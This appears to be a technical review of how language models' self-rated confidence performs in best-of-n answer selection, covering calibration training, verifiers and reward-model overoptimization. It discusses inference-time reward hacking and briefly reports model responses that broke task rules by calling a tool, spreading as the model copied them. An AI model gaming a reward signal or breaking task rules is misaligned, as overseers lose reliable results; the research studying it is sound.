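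- **Noising.** They replaced the state with an average over high-confidence and low-confidence trials, which partly disrupted the ratings.
- **Swapping.** They moved the state from a low-confidence trial into a high-confidence one. The rating fell, although the question and answer stayed the same, and the reverse swap raised it.

Steering, patching and noising had no such effect one token later. The written rating therefore seems to draw on an assessment the model forms by the end of its answer. The stored states also explained variation in the ratings that the answer's token probabilities did not explain.

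These experiments show where a rating comes from, but a rating can accurately reflect a mistaken assessment. Gemma's ratings had an AUROC of 0.71 across questions in this set-up. The experiments didn't test whether the stored assessment can be used to rank several answers to the same question.

A more direct approach is to train a probe, here a simple classifier that predicts from the model's hidden states whether an answer is right. Cacioli (2026), in *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, trained probes on Gemma 3 4B's answers to 2,000 TriviaQA questions and tested them on 1,000 others. The model's stated confidence barely distinguished right answers from wrong ones, with 97.7% of ratings at the maximum and an AUROC of 0.554. Six probes, covering three layers and two positions in the text, had AUROCs from 0.619 to 0.837.

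So the model's states contained far more information about correctness than its written numbers did. But a probe can't show that the model itself uses that information, and these results provide little evidence about choosing among answers to the same question. Three of the six probes read a state from before the answer, and all three beat the stated confidence. That state is the same for every candidate because the preceding text is the same, so these probes would give all the candidates for a question the same score. They must have learned which questions the model tends to get wrong. The best probe read the last token of the answer, but part of its 0.837 may also come from differences in difficulty between questions.

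### Reading the probabilities behind the digits

The easiest remedy is to keep the prompt and look at the probabilities the model assigned when it generated its confidence score. In the Amazon study *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé found that Qwen3-32B used only eight distinct confidence values on SST-2, a test of whether film reviews are positive or negative. More than half of its ratings were exactly 95%. On three other classification datasets it used 11 or 12 values.

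Their method replaces the written number with its expected value. If $x_1$ is the tens digit and $x_2$ the units digit, the score is

$$c = \sum_{d=0}^{9} 10d\,P(x_1=d) + \sum_{d=0}^{9} d\,P(x_2=d)$$

Suppose a model writes "95" for two candidates, with these probabilities behind the digits:

| Candidate | Tens digit | Units digit | Written | Expected value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 (90%), 8 (10%) | 5 (80%), 8 (20%) | 95 | 94.6 |
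| B | 9 (70%), 8 (20%), 7 (10%) | 5 (90%), 0 (10%) | 95 | 90.5 |

For A, the tens digit contributes $10 \times (0.9 \times 9 + 0.1 \times 8) = 89$ and the units digit contributes $0.8 \times 5 + 0.2 \times 8 = 5.6$, for an expected score of 94.6. For B, the contributions are 86 and 4.5, for an expected score of 90.5. A's expected score is about four points higher, even though the written scores tie.

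The formula treats the two digits as independent, but they aren't. It uses the units probabilities that follow a 9, and these might differ after an 8. This typically shifts the score by a point or so, enough to reorder candidates with very close scores. A rating of 100 causes a bigger problem because it starts with a 1. If a model has a 20% chance of starting with 1 and an 80% chance of starting with 9, the formula gives the first digit 74 points, compared with 90 if the model were certain to start with 9. A higher chance of 100 therefore lowers the score, so a program would have to handle 100 separately. The method also needs access to token probabilities and a model that writes each digit as its own token.

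Using the digit probabilities gets rid of ties. The number of distinct values rose from between 8 and 12 to between 630 and 2,227 with no extra compute, but average AUROC only rose from 0.661 to 0.670. AUROC already gives ties half credit, so breaking them at random wouldn't change it, and any gain has to come from breaking them correctly more often than not. If 30% of the pairs of right and wrong answers had been tied and nothing else had changed, a gain of 0.009 would mean that the digit probabilities ranked only 53% of those pairs correctly.

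The method looks better on the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which rose by 2.3 points. To reach 98% accuracy on SST-2, a system using the written scores had to reject the least confident 39.7% of answers, because no threshold lay between two large groups of tied answers. With expected values, it had to reject 28.1%. This helps a system decide when to abstain, but best-of-n selection doesn't need a threshold.

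Wang and colleagues tried a simpler version on Qwen3-8B after training it for better confidence, using only the first digit after the decimal point. AUROC rose from 0.824 to 0.836 on math and from 0.694 to 0.697 on other tasks. Both studies compared answers across questions. The closest evidence for answers to the same question comes from Taubenfeld and colleagues, who compared a written 0 or 1 with the probability behind it. Using the probability raised within-question discrimination from 52.2% to 62.3%. This gain is much larger, but their written score had only two values, so there was more lost information to recover.

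### Adding agreement among samples

Best-of-n selection already pays for several answers, and how often they agree is a second source of information. Del, Kängsepp and colleagues (2026), in *How Uncertainty Estimation Scales with Sampling in Reasoning Models*, combined it with stated confidence in three open reasoning models: gpt-oss-20b, Qwen3-30B-A3B and an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek-R1 model. They took the majority answer to each question and computed

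$$s = \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{share of samples that agree}) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,(\text{average confidence of those samples})$$

Averaging can itself break some ties, since ratings of 90 and 95 average to 92.5. These are the AUROCs over 17 tasks:

| Tasks | Confidence, 1 sample | Confidence, 8 samples | Agreement, 8 samples | Combined, 2 samples | Combined, 8 samples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math (3) | 0.713 | 0.814 | 0.794 | 0.842 | 0.884 |
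| Other STEM (8) | 0.738 | 0.783 | 0.755 | 0.802 | 0.820 |
| Humanities (6) | 0.685 | 0.726 | 0.713 | 0.749 | 0.770 |

The combined score with two samples beat either signal alone with eight samples. The paper's reported gain of up to 12 points on average is for math, and it depends heavily on one small test of 60 AIME competition problems, where AUROC rose by 23 points, from 0.664 to 0.895. On the two larger math tests, it rose by 7 and 9 points, much closer to the 6.4 points in the other two groups.

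All of this concerns whether to trust the majority answer, so the comparison is only across questions. When two samples disagreed, the program picked one at random. The stated confidences affected the score but not the choice of answer.

The formula could also score each distinct answer to a question. In the coat example, the correct answer, 54, has two of the five votes and an average confidence of 0.90, for a score of 0.65. The wrong answer, 52, has three votes and an average confidence of 0.867, so it wins with a score of 0.73. With equal weights, 54 would need an average confidence 0.2 higher than 52's to make up for having one fewer vote. Compressed scores almost never differ by that much, so the combined score would rarely change the result of a plain vote. Softmax rescaling avoids this by magnifying small differences, and in Taubenfeld and colleagues' tests on answers to the same question,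 it made P(True) slightly better than a plain vote.

### Replacing one rating with several checks

Two answers can get the same confidence score even when one has much less support. Suppose a question asks for a novelist from Lisbon who trained as a doctor and published a first novel in 1979. A wrong candidate that meets only two of these three conditions might still get a 95, the same as the right one. If a program checks each condition separately, the right candidate scores 3 out of 3 and the wrong one scores 2 out of 3.

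*FINEVERIFY* (Zhao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) applies this idea to agents that search the web to answer complicated questions. The model first breaks the question into conditions that a correct answer must meet. For each candidate, it then searches for evidence on every condition and labels the condition supported, contradicted or not found. The candidate's score is the share of conditions labeled supported. The list of conditions is the same for every candidate, and the program stops early if one candidate meets every condition.

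This remedy has the best evidence for selection among those covered here, because the researchers directly tested how often each method picked a correct answer from four candidates for the same question. The figures count only questions with at least one correct candidate. The "overall score" method also searched for evidence but asked the model for one confidence score per candidate, based on the share of requirements the evidence supported.

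| Model and benchmark | FineVerify | Highest stated confidence | Highest overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini, BrowseComp-Plus | 99.2% | 97.6% | 95.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, DeepSearchQA | 89.0% | 87.9% | 86.1% |
| GPT-5-mini, xbench-DeepSearch | 80.3% | 78.8% | 74.2% |
| GPT-5-mini, GAIA-Search | 89.7% | 82.8% | 87.9% |
| GPT-5-mini, average | 90.7% | 88.5% | 87.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, BrowseComp-Plus | 95.0% | 90.7% | 90.0% |
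| Gemini 3 Flash, DeepSearchQA | 94.2% | 93.7% | 93.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, xbench-DeepSearch | 89.6% | 86.6% | 86.6% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, GAIA-Search | 96.8% | 98.4% | 96.8% |
| Gemini 3 Flash, average | 94.1% | 92.4% | 92.0% |

These percentages are high partly because many questions had several correct candidates. Based on the paper's accuracy figures, a random pick would have scored about 80% for GPT-5-mini and 87% for Gemini. Stated confidence closed about 40% of the gap between random and perfect selection for both models, and FineVerify closed about 54%.

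Plain stated confidence did surprisingly well. Choosing the candidate with the highest stated confidence gave GPT-5-mini an overall accuracy of 65.8%, against 60.1% for a majority vote, whereas best-of-n lost to the vote in Taubenfeld and colleagues' experiments. Voting is poorly suited to search questions because the right answer may turn up only once among plausible wrong ones. Stated confidence may work well on them, since an agent that failed to find evidence has an obvious reason to give a low number. The paper doesn't report how compressed the ratings were, so it shows that separate checks can improve on stated confidence, but not that they help when the scores are clustered at the maximum.

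With four candidates, FineVerify's lead over stated confidence is also small, at 1.6 points of overall accuracy for GPT-5-mini and 1.4 for Gemini, or about nine and eight questions out of more than 500. The lead grew with more candidates. On BrowseComp-Plus, GPT-5-mini's accuracy with FineVerify rose from 60.5% with four candidates to 70.0% with 16, while the methods that used a single score per candidate leveled off or improved slowly. The researchers had corrected ten faulty questions in this benchmark that FineVerify helped to find, which could slightly favor the method, but they also tested it on a separate, uncorrected sample.

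The overall-score method also searched for evidence but did slightly worse than stated confidence, so searching alone doesn't explain the improvement. How strict the checks are also matters. When the group counted "not found" as support, GPT-5-mini's accuracy on BrowseComp-Plus fell from 60.5% to 50.5%, barely above the 49.5% of a single attempt. Wrong candidates often meet most of the conditions. In a small hand-reviewed sample, Gemini labeled 80.7% of the conditions for wrong answers as supported, compared with 96.9% for right ones, and the reviewers agreed with nearly all of its labels.

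The method suits questions that split into several conditions. The price of the coat is a single condition, so checking it gives only 0 or 1, and ties reappear. The steps of a math solution could be checked one by one instead, but candidates would take different steps, so their scores would no longer be based on the same list of checks.

### Rewarding honest confidence

Training is the most expensive remedy, and it changes the scores themselves. It usually relies on the Brier score, the squared difference between confidence and outcome. Suppose an answer has probability $p$ of being right and the model reports confidence $c$. The expected penalty is

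$$p(1-c)^2 + (1-p)c^2 = p(1-p) + (c-p)^2$$

Changing $c$ doesn't affect the first term on the right, and the second is zero only when $c = p$, so the best report is the true probability. For an answer with a 70% chance of being right, the average penalty is 0.21 for reporting 0.70 and about 0.27 for reporting 0.95. Unlike the linear bonus in PPO-C, the Brier penalty can make an intermediate value the best choice.

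Damani, Puri and colleagues used this penalty in *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2026), which introduced reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR). As Wang and colleagues describe it, a response with correctness $z$ (1 or 0) and confidence $c$ earns

$$R = z - (c - z)^2$$

RLCR's reward favors the answer most likely to be right, because a model that honestly reports its probability $p$ of being correct earns $p - p(1-p) = p^2$ on average. A hopeless answer given with zero confidence avoids a penalty but also earns no reward. RLCR needs answers that a program can check, whereas PPO-M can learn from ordinary preference pairs.

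A model can earn most of the reward by learning which questions are hard, which doesn't help with choosing among answers to the same question. Take the earlier toy model, which gets half its questions right 95% of the time and the other half right 5% of the time. Reporting 0.5 for everything gives an average penalty of 0.25. Reporting 0.95 for easy questions and 0.05 for hard ones cuts the penalty by 81%, to 0.0475, even though all answers to the same question still get the same score. The model would earn more reward by also distinguishing right answers from wrong ones within each question, but that could remove at most the remaining 0.0475.

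When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B with RLCR on math problems, ECE on eight math benchmarks fell from 0.344 to 0.145, and AUROC rose from 0.719 to 0.824. On eight other benchmarks, ECE fell from 0.469 to 0.312 and AUROC rose from 0.657 to 0.694. During training, however, AUROC fell from 0.71–0.74 to 0.64–0.68 across RLCR and two similar methods, even as calibration improved.

A possible explanation is that the model got better at judging how hard a question is, but not at judging whether a particular answer is right. Training discarded questions on which all eight sampled responses were right or all were wrong. If the training curves come from the remaining questions, they cover a narrower range of difficulty than the benchmarks, where a model can raise its AUROC just by giving lower scores to hard questions.

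Wang, Ma and Liu (2025), in *Let the Model Distribute Its Doubt*, also found that RLCR can improve calibration without improving ranking. On multiple-choice tests, Qwen3-4B's ECE fell from 0.425 to 0.318 after training, but its AUROC also fell, from 0.658 to 0.624. On open-ended questions, both measures improved. Their own method, which has the model spread its confidence over all the possible answers together, reached an AUROC of 0.705 on the multiple-choice tests. All these comparisons were across questions.

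### Teaching the difference between answers

If a model almost never writes a low confidence, reinforcement learning has few chances to reward one. CalibSFT, the remedy that Wang and colleagues proposed in September 2026, is a round of supervised fine-tuning that gets the model to use the whole scale first. They sampled 50 responses to each of about 37,000 math problems, 1.85 million in all, and gave each response the target

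$$c^* = \tfrac{1}{2}q + \tfrac{1}{2}z$$

where $q$ is the share of the 50 responses that were right and $z$ is 1 if this response was right and 0 if not. On a problem that the model solves 40% of the time, right responses get a target of 0.70 and wrong ones 0.20. The average over all 50 is still 0.40, so the targets stay calibrated. Right responses always get a target 0.5 higher than wrong responses to the same problem.

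The final training set had the same number of examples for each of 100 confidence values. The model learned to write the target confidence for every response, but it learned the reasoning and answer only from correct responses, so that it wouldn't copy mistakes.

Starting RLCR from this model raised AUROC from 0.824 to 0.863 on the math benchmarks and from 0.694 to 0.713 on the others. ECE fell to 0.086 on math and 0.182 on the others. AUROC also rose on both sets of benchmarks for each of the four other reinforcement learning methods tested. On the non-math benchmarks, the most common rating made up 33% of all ratings after RLCR alone and under 4% with CalibSFT, so ties should be much rarer.

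A smaller experiment that varied the weight on $q$ gives the most informative result for selection. When all the weight is on $q$, every response to a problem gets the same target, so the targets reflect only the problem's difficulty. The targets are 0 or 1 when $q$ has no weight.

| Training targets | Math AUROC | Math Brier score | Other AUROC | Other Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.719 | 0.332 | 0.657 | 0.452 |
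| Difficulty only | 0.733 | 0.199 | 0.572 | 0.357 |
| Half difficulty, half correctness | 0.797 | 0.177 | 0.678 | 0.308 |
| Correctness only | 0.681 | 0.325 | 0.592 | 0.389 |

Training on difficulty alone cut the Brier score on math by 40% and hardly changed AUROC. On the other benchmarks, the Brier score improved while AUROC got much worse. The training targets contained nothing that could help choose between two answers to the same question, yet the training would look successful if judged only by calibration.

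The mixed targets did clearly better than difficulty alone, which suggests that the model learned something about individual responses. This evidence is indirect, because the AUROCs pool all the responses in a benchmark. On MATH-500, with four responses to each of 500 problems, only 3,000 of about two million possible pairs come from the same problem, so the pooled AUROC would barely change even if the scores no longer ranked responses to the same problem correctly.

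Cacioli tried a less resource-intensive kind of supervised training on Gemma 3 4B, the model whose probes did so much better than its stated confidence. The training was meant to teach the model to state, in a single response, the confidence that agreement among ten samples would justify. The target was 95% if all ten samples were right and 5% if none were. The registered plan kept only questions whose most common answer was correct, so that the model wouldn't learn wrong answers.

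That plan failed, with AUROC falling from 0.554 to 0.509 and accuracy from 57.2% to 49.6%. The filter had removed nearly all the examples of low confidence, so the model learned to write 95% even more often. Under the registered rules, the project should have stopped there.

Cacioli then made a second, unregistered attempt on all 2,000 questions, including 893 with a wrong majority answer. This time AUROC rose to 0.774 on new TriviaQA questions, while a control model trained on shuffled targets stayed at 0.501. On MMLU, which wasn't in the training data, AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616. Accuracy on TriviaQA fell to 49.7%, almost exactly as it had in the first attempt, so the wrong answers in the training data probably didn't cause the drop.

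The rescued model still isn't much use for selection. It wrote 5% or 95% for 992 of the 1,000 test questions, so most candidates for a question would probably tie. Each training question also had only one answer, and its target depended on how often the model got that question right, so, as with the difficulty-only targets, the model was not trained to prefer one answer to another.

Cacioli tested the model on one answer per question, but one part of the analysis comes closer to choosing among sampled answers because it compares only questions of similar difficulty. Among questions that Gemma got right four to seven times out of ten, where choosing well would help a great deal, AUROC fell by 0.233 after training. The size of the drop is uncertain because few questions are in that range, but there is no sign of the improvement that appeared when easy and hard questions were mixed.

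## Do self-scores fail as badly as reward models when more answers are sampled?

A score that separates right answers from wrong ones fairly well can still make results worse when a program uses it to choose among many candidates. Reward models have often failed this way, and overoptimization can make the chosen answer worse on average than a single attempt.

Self-scores may be safer than reward models because they are compressed. When most candidates tie at the top of the scale, the ceiling formula implies that extra samples don't help but do little harm. Reward models rarely give two answers exactly the same score, so a single answer usually scores highest, and it may be the one the reward model overrates most.

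The opposing argument is that a model makes systematic errors when it scores its own answers. The training that led it to produce a wrong answer also affects the score it gives that answer. If it reliably overrates one kind of wrong answer, sampling more candidates gives that kind more chances to appear and be chosen. A separate model would at least make different errors.

### How a reward model's choices get worse

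*Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton, 2022) is the standard reference. Papers on best-of-n still cite it for a curve in which true quality rises with the number of candidates and then falls, even though the reward model's scores for the chosen answers keep rising.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, show how steep the fall can be. They sampled up to 512 answers per question from Llama 3.2 3B, scored them with an open reward model called OASST, and checked the highest-scoring answer against the answer key. They also tested a remedy based on pessimism, which means lowering the score of any answer the reward model may not be equipped to judge. A small network learns to predict the reward model's hidden states on typical answers. Its predictions are poor on unusual answers, so the program subtracts the prediction error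 from the reward:

$$\hat r_{\text{pess}}(x,y) = \hat r(x,y) - \lambda\,\alpha(x,y)$$

Here $\hat r$ is the reward for answer $y$ to question $x$, $\alpha$ is the prediction error, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty.

| Benchmark | Reward model, best result at any n | Reward model, n = 512 | Reward minus penalty, n = 512 | Penalty alone, n = 512 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 79.3% | 71.5% | 81.1% | 80.3% |
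| MATH-500 | 11.5% | 8.5% | 10.1% | 11.9% |
| BBH-Hard | 17.3% | 1.7% | 11.0% | 22.1% |

The last column ignores the reward and returns the most typical answer. On BBH-Hard (Big-Bench-Hard), this was right about twice as often as the combined score, so including the reward model hurt accuracy there. The penalty network was trained only on GSM8K questions, which makes its success on the other two benchmarks more impressive.

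*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues, 2025) compares the problem to the winner's curse in auctions, where the highest bidder tends to be whoever overestimated the item most. Suppose equally good answers get scores with random errors that follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. The highest-scoring of 10 answers is overrated by 1.54 on average, and the highest-scoring of 100 by 2.51. Overrating the winner doesn't lower quality here, because the answers are equally good, but quality falls when the largest overestimates belong to worse answers.

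The paper also proves that as n grows, true quality either moves in one direction throughout or turns exactly once. This allows four patterns: steady improvement, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and steady decline. The paper calls the rise and fall "inevitable", but its theorem also allows scores for which quality never falls.

Khalaf and colleagues state the theorem for any bounded measure of true quality, which is too general. Suppose the average quality of answers at rank $u$ is $Q(u) = u - 0.5u^{10} + 0.2u^{100}$. Best-of-n then has an expected quality of

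$$V_n = \frac{n}{n+1} - \frac{0.5\,n}{n+10} + \frac{0.2\,n}{n+100}$$

which rises from 0.46 at one candidate to 0.68 at seven, drops to 0.63 at around 55, and then climbs towards 0.70. Gui and colleagues prove a safer version, in which the best-of-n curve can't turn more often than $Q$ does. With one turn in $Q$, a developer can stop adding candidates at the first sign of a decline. With more turns, that may be premature.

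### Why the highest scores matter most

A score can rank most pairs of correct and wrong candidates properly even when the highest-scoring candidates are mostly wrong. Suppose 40% of candidates are correct, and scores are normally distributed, with a mean of 0.5 and a standard deviation of 1 for correct candidates and a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1.5 for wrong ones. The AUROC is then about 0.61, close to the average within-question discrimination that Taubenfeld and colleagues measured for P(True).

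For these numbers, the odds that a candidate with score $s$ is correct come to

$$\frac{P(\text{correct}\mid s)}{P(\text{wrong}\mid s)} = \exp\left(\frac{s^2}{4.5} - \frac{(s-0.5)^2}{2}\right)$$

An answer's chance of being correct is 52% at a score of 1, 44% at 2, 25% at 3 and 7% at 4. Wrong answers have lower scores on average but a wider spread, so they supply nearly all the extreme scores. A set of 128 candidates almost always includes such a score, while a set of two is unlikely to.

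Now cap the same scores at 1, so that every higher score becomes 1, and break ties at random:

| Candidates | Best-of-n accuracy, no cap | Best-of-n accuracy, capped at 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 40% |
| 2 | 45% | 46% |
| 4 | 45% | 46% |
| 8 | 40% | 45% |
| 16 | 34% | 45% |
| 128 | 13% | 45% |

Capping the scores improves selection because the information it discards was misleading. This is the best argument that compressed scores are safe, but it depends on where the cap falls. With a cap at 0, 58% of candidates are tied and accuracy settles at 48%. With a cap at 2, only 8% are tied, most of them wrong, and accuracy falls to 33%, below that of a single attempt.

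Compression protects only by creating ties, because squeezing the uncapped scores into a narrower range without changing their order would leave every choice the same. It may therefore protect a written rating that is 95 for nearly every answer, but it does little for P(True), whose values can cluster near 1 without tying.

Gui and colleagues worked out how different kinds of error affect best-of-n when true quality is bounded and a score equals quality plus independent random error. If the errors follow a bell curve, quality keeps improving with more candidates. With Laplace errors, which produce extreme values more often, quality levels off above the average of a single attempt. With very heavy-tailed errors, extreme scores eventually carry no information about quality, and best-of-n falls back to that average. It falls below the average only if the errors depend on quality, like the wider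 spread for wrong answers described above.

They then looked for bad tails in practice, using 13 trained reward models on five sets of tasks with 32 answers per prompt. In six of the 65 combinations of model and task set, the top-scored answers were worse than average, and all six were on MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python programs. With three of these reward models, accuracy was highest at one candidate. By 32 candidates it had dropped 16.5 points for Starling-7B, 17.1 for InternLM2-7B and 7.6 for the much larger Nemotron-340B. With a fourth, Eurus-RM-7B, accuracy peaked at two candidates and then dropped 5.9 points.

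Reward models can do worse than no selection, but with up to 32 candidates most of them didn't. The measurement of the top scores was only slightly better than ordinary ranking accuracy at predicting where a limit on n would help (AUROCs of 0.983 and 0.972, a difference that could be chance). Most of the failing reward models ranked answers poorly enough for a standard test to catch, unlike the artificial example, which had a tolerable AUROC despite its problem.

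### Ranking 128 of a model's own answers

The largest test of self-scores comes from Buvanesh and colleagues. They had Qwen3.5-4B and GPT-OSS-20B each write 128 answers per problem and then rate their own work. The problems came from a 2025 high-school math competition (HMMT), recent programming contests (LiveCodeBench v6) and a collection of logic puzzles and games (Reasoning Gym). They compared three ways of collecting ratings:

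- **Pointwise scoring** rates each candidate on its own, and the program averages repeated ratings.
- **V1** rates candidates in pairs and runs a tournament in which candidates with similar scores meet.
- **SCORPIO**, their own method, shuffles the candidates into random groups of four, rates each group in one call, and reshuffles for the next round.

SCORPIO's highest accuracy was 2 to 7 points above the better of the other two on math and puzzles, and about the same on code. But accuracy still leveled off well below pass@128. The gap averaged 14.3 percentage points across two models and three benchmarks, so on about one problem in seven the program returned a wrong answer even though the model had written a correct one.

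To find out why, they split the ranking error into two parts. Take a correct and a wrong candidate for the same problem, and let $p$ be the chance that the wrong one scores at least as high when the model repeats the whole scoring procedure. Then

$$p = \underbrace{p^2}_{\text{squared bias}} + \underbrace{p(1-p)}_{\text{variance}}$$

Variance measures how much the order changes between runs, and bias is large when the order is consistently wrong. If the model misorders a pair 10% of the time, squared bias is 0.01 and variance is 0.09. At 90%, variance is still 0.09 but squared bias is 0.81.

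Extra ratings can fix only some of these errors. Suppose a correct answer's ratings average 8.0, a wrong one's average 8.5, and both follow bell curves with a standard deviation of 1. With a single rating each, the wrong answer wins 64% of the time. With 20 ratings each, it wins 94% of the time, because averaging reduces the random variation that sometimes lets the correct answer win. If the averages were swapped, the wrong answer would win 36% of the time with one rating each and 6% with 20.

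The results fit this account. Between 10 and 20 rounds of SCORPIO, variance dropped by 19% to 28%, while squared bias changed by at most 8%. After 20 rounds, bias, which more ratings won't remove, made up 66% to 87% of the ranking error. By extrapolating fitted variance curves to an unlimited number of rounds, the group estimated that this share would eventually reach 91% to 99%.

This seems to strongly support the view that self-scores misrank systematically, but $p$ counts ties as errors. If a correct and a wrong candidate both get the top rating every time, $p$ is 1 and the whole error counts as bias, just as it would if the wrong candidate always scored higher. The difference matters for the argument over safety, because a permanent tie is no worse than a random choice between the two answers, while a permanent preference for the wrong answer means the correct one can never beat it. Averaging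 ratings from changing groups should break most ties, so real misranking probably accounts for much of the bias, but we can't tell how much from the published split.

The ranking error is low compared with earlier results. For Qwen3.5-4B after 20 rounds, it was 0.17 on HMMT and 0.23 on LiveCodeBench, even with ties counted as errors. The model rated the correct candidate higher in 83% and 77% of pairs, compared with the 62.3% that Taubenfeld and colleagues reported for a one-token P(True). The two studies used different models and tasks, and Buvanesh and colleagues also let the model reason at length before rating.

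Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger model, had the same problem on Terminal-Bench 2.1. It made eight attempts at each task and compared summaries of them to choose one. Its selection accuracy leveled off about 9 points below pass@8, and again variance kept shrinking while bias did not.

### Scoring answers side by side

Joint scoring helps because it shows the model where answers disagree. Buvanesh and colleagues illustrate this with an HMMT problem that asks for the smallest possible product of three positive numbers. The conditions allow two products, 576 and 1/576, so the correct answer is 1/576. Of GPT-OSS-20B's 128 answers, 45 were correct and 67 gave 576, so a majority vote picks the wrong answer. The wrong answer comes from assuming that all three numbers are greater than 1, but the problem requires only that they be positive.

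The model rated one of the wrong answers 20 times on its own and 20 times in random groups of four. On its own, the answer got a 10 in 19 of the 20 ratings, with a mean of 9.95. In groups, it got a 1 or a 2 in 17 of 20, with a mean of 2.60. In one group, three answers were 576 and one was 1/576. The model compared them, found that numbers below 1 were allowed, checked that they worked, and gave the three wrong answers a 1 and the correct one a 10.

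This is evidence against treating a high self-score as fixed. The model could recognize the mistake, but reading the solution by itself gave it no reason to question the assumption. A model can therefore score an answer near the maximum when rating it alone, yet recognize the mistake when comparing it with another answer.

The method works best when correct answers are fairly common. On this problem, a given wrong answer shares its random group of four with at least one correct answer about 73% of the time. If only one of the 128 answers were correct, that would fall to 2.4%, so most wrong answers would be scored without a correct one for comparison. Larger groups would make that comparison more likely, but groups of eight increased bias on the programming problems. Buvanesh and colleagues suggest that comparing so many answers at once may be harder for the model.

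Some of the bias is also specific to the model doing the rating. When GPT-OSS-20B rated Qwen3.5-4B's answers, the accuracy of the selected answer rose from 67.6% to 75.0% on HMMT and from 57.0% to 71.6% on LiveCodeBench. GPT-OSS-20B is a stronger model, so this doesn't isolate the effect of using a different model to rate the answers. Gemma 4 E4B is a fairer comparison because it had about the same bias as Qwen on LiveCodeBench (0.17 against 0.18). The two models still disagreed on 13.9% of pairs, with Qwen right on 6.2% and Gemma right on 7.7%. They would have disagreed much less if a wrong answer were equally convincing to every model of similar ability.

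### Does self-score accuracy fall as n grows?

The results so far mostly come from holding the number of candidates at 128 and varying the number of ratings. The important test for overoptimization varies the number of candidates instead, which Buvanesh and colleagues did with V1 and GPT-OSS-20B on LiveCodeBench. Going from 8 to 128 candidates raised selection accuracy modestly, with diminishing gains, while the gap to pass@n grew from about 5 points to 11.

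Two smaller tests described earlier gave similar results. Accuracy rose slightly when Taubenfeld and colleagues used P(True) to choose from ten candidates instead of five, and Zhao and colleagues' single-score methods got no worse as the number of candidates rose from 4 to 16. None of these studies shows accuracy falling for verbalized confidence or P(True) as n grows. But the only study with more than 16 candidates uses pairwise comparisons, and a single written rating or a one-token P(True) might behave differently at 128.

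There is a warning in related work on token-level certainty, which also comes from the answering model. Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, measured how far a model's token probabilities were from uniform, averaged over the answer. They call the result self-certainty and used it in several ways on the MATH benchmark with Llama 3.1 8B:

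| Method | 8 candidates | 64 candidates |
|---|---|---|
| First usable answer | 49.1% | 49.1% |
| Candidate with the highest self-certainty | 54.6% | 56.7% |
| Majority vote | 58.6% | 63.4% |
| Vote weighted by self-certainty rank | 58.9% | 64.1% |
| Answer with the highest average self-certainty | 46.9% | 32.9% |

Best-of-n with self-certainty improved slowly, much like V1. The method in the last row collapsed to well below a single attempt. It groups candidates by final answer and compares the groups' average scores. An answer that appears only once is judged on one score, so a lucky high score can beat a common answer with an unremarkable average. With 64 candidates, there are many more one-off answers and therefore more lucky scores. This is the same winner's curse, but with scores from the answering model itself.

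On LiveBench-Math, a newer set of math problems, every measure of certainty except self-certainty stalled or declined after 16 candidates. One of them, based on the probabilities of the chosen tokens, tended to favor responses that repeated themselves or stopped without reaching an answer. Kang and colleagues removed responses without an answer before selecting, so a system that left them in might have done worse. A score can therefore fail as more answers are sampled even when it comes from the model that wrote them.

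Larger pools can also hurt methods that do something other than select an answer. In recursive self-aggregation, a model repeatedly reads several of its own answers and writes improved ones. Buvanesh and colleagues found that increasing the pool from 8 to 128 lowered GPT-OSS-20B's final accuracy on LiveCodeBench by 6 points. On one problem, responses that broke the rules by trying to call a tool grew from 5.8% to 40% of the pool, apparently because the model was copying them. Having the model rate its own answers and dropping the lower-rated half after each round made larger pools helpful again, and accuracy on that problem rose from 40% to 87%.

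### Comparisons with trained scorers

To compare self-scores with reward models properly, a researcher would have both score the same candidates and report accuracy at each n. The extra work is small. If a pool contains $K$ candidates in ascending order of score, with no ties, the candidate at position $j$ wins a random draw of $n$ with probability

$$\binom{j-1}{n-1}\Big/\binom{K}{n}$$

A single scored pool of 128 therefore gives exact results for every smaller n, unless the candidates are scored jointly. Joint ratings depend on which candidates appear together, so the program would have to rate each smaller pool again. None of the studies discussed here reports this comparison, before or after preference tuning, so the evidence is indirect.

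The closest test is another experiment by Buvanesh and colleagues, in which scores guide a search. GPT-OSS-20B starts many solutions in parallel. After every 2,048 tokens, for up to four rounds, a scorer rates the unfinished solutions and the program drops the lowest quarter. They compared the model's own joint ratings with DeepConf, which uses token probabilities, and ThinkPRM, a 1.5-billion-parameter process reward model (one trained to rate partial solutions). On LiveCodeBench, self-scoring peaked 10 points above the better of the other two. On AIME 2024, it peaked at about the same accuracy as DeepConf.

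Self-scores did better than ThinkPRM here, but the comparison was hardly fair. ThinkPRM is much smaller than the model it was judging, and it rated solutions one at a time. It was also trained on math, which the group thinks explains its weak results on code. Each method also pruned different solutions, so the final pools weren't the same.

In *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025) make a different kind of comparison, with majority voting as the common baseline. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter verifier to score correct math solutions above wrong ones, then used it on 32 answers per question from a 32-billion-parameter DeepSeek model.

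| Benchmark | Single attempt | Majority vote | Highest verifier score | Vote weighted by verifier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 67.0% | 83.4% | 79.1% | 85.6% |
| AIME 2025 | 51.9% | 66.6% | 60.8% | 68.8% |
| LiveBench Math | 62.1% | 67.0% | 64.1% | 67.5% |
| GPQA | 56.9% | 63.5% | 63.9% | 65.0% |

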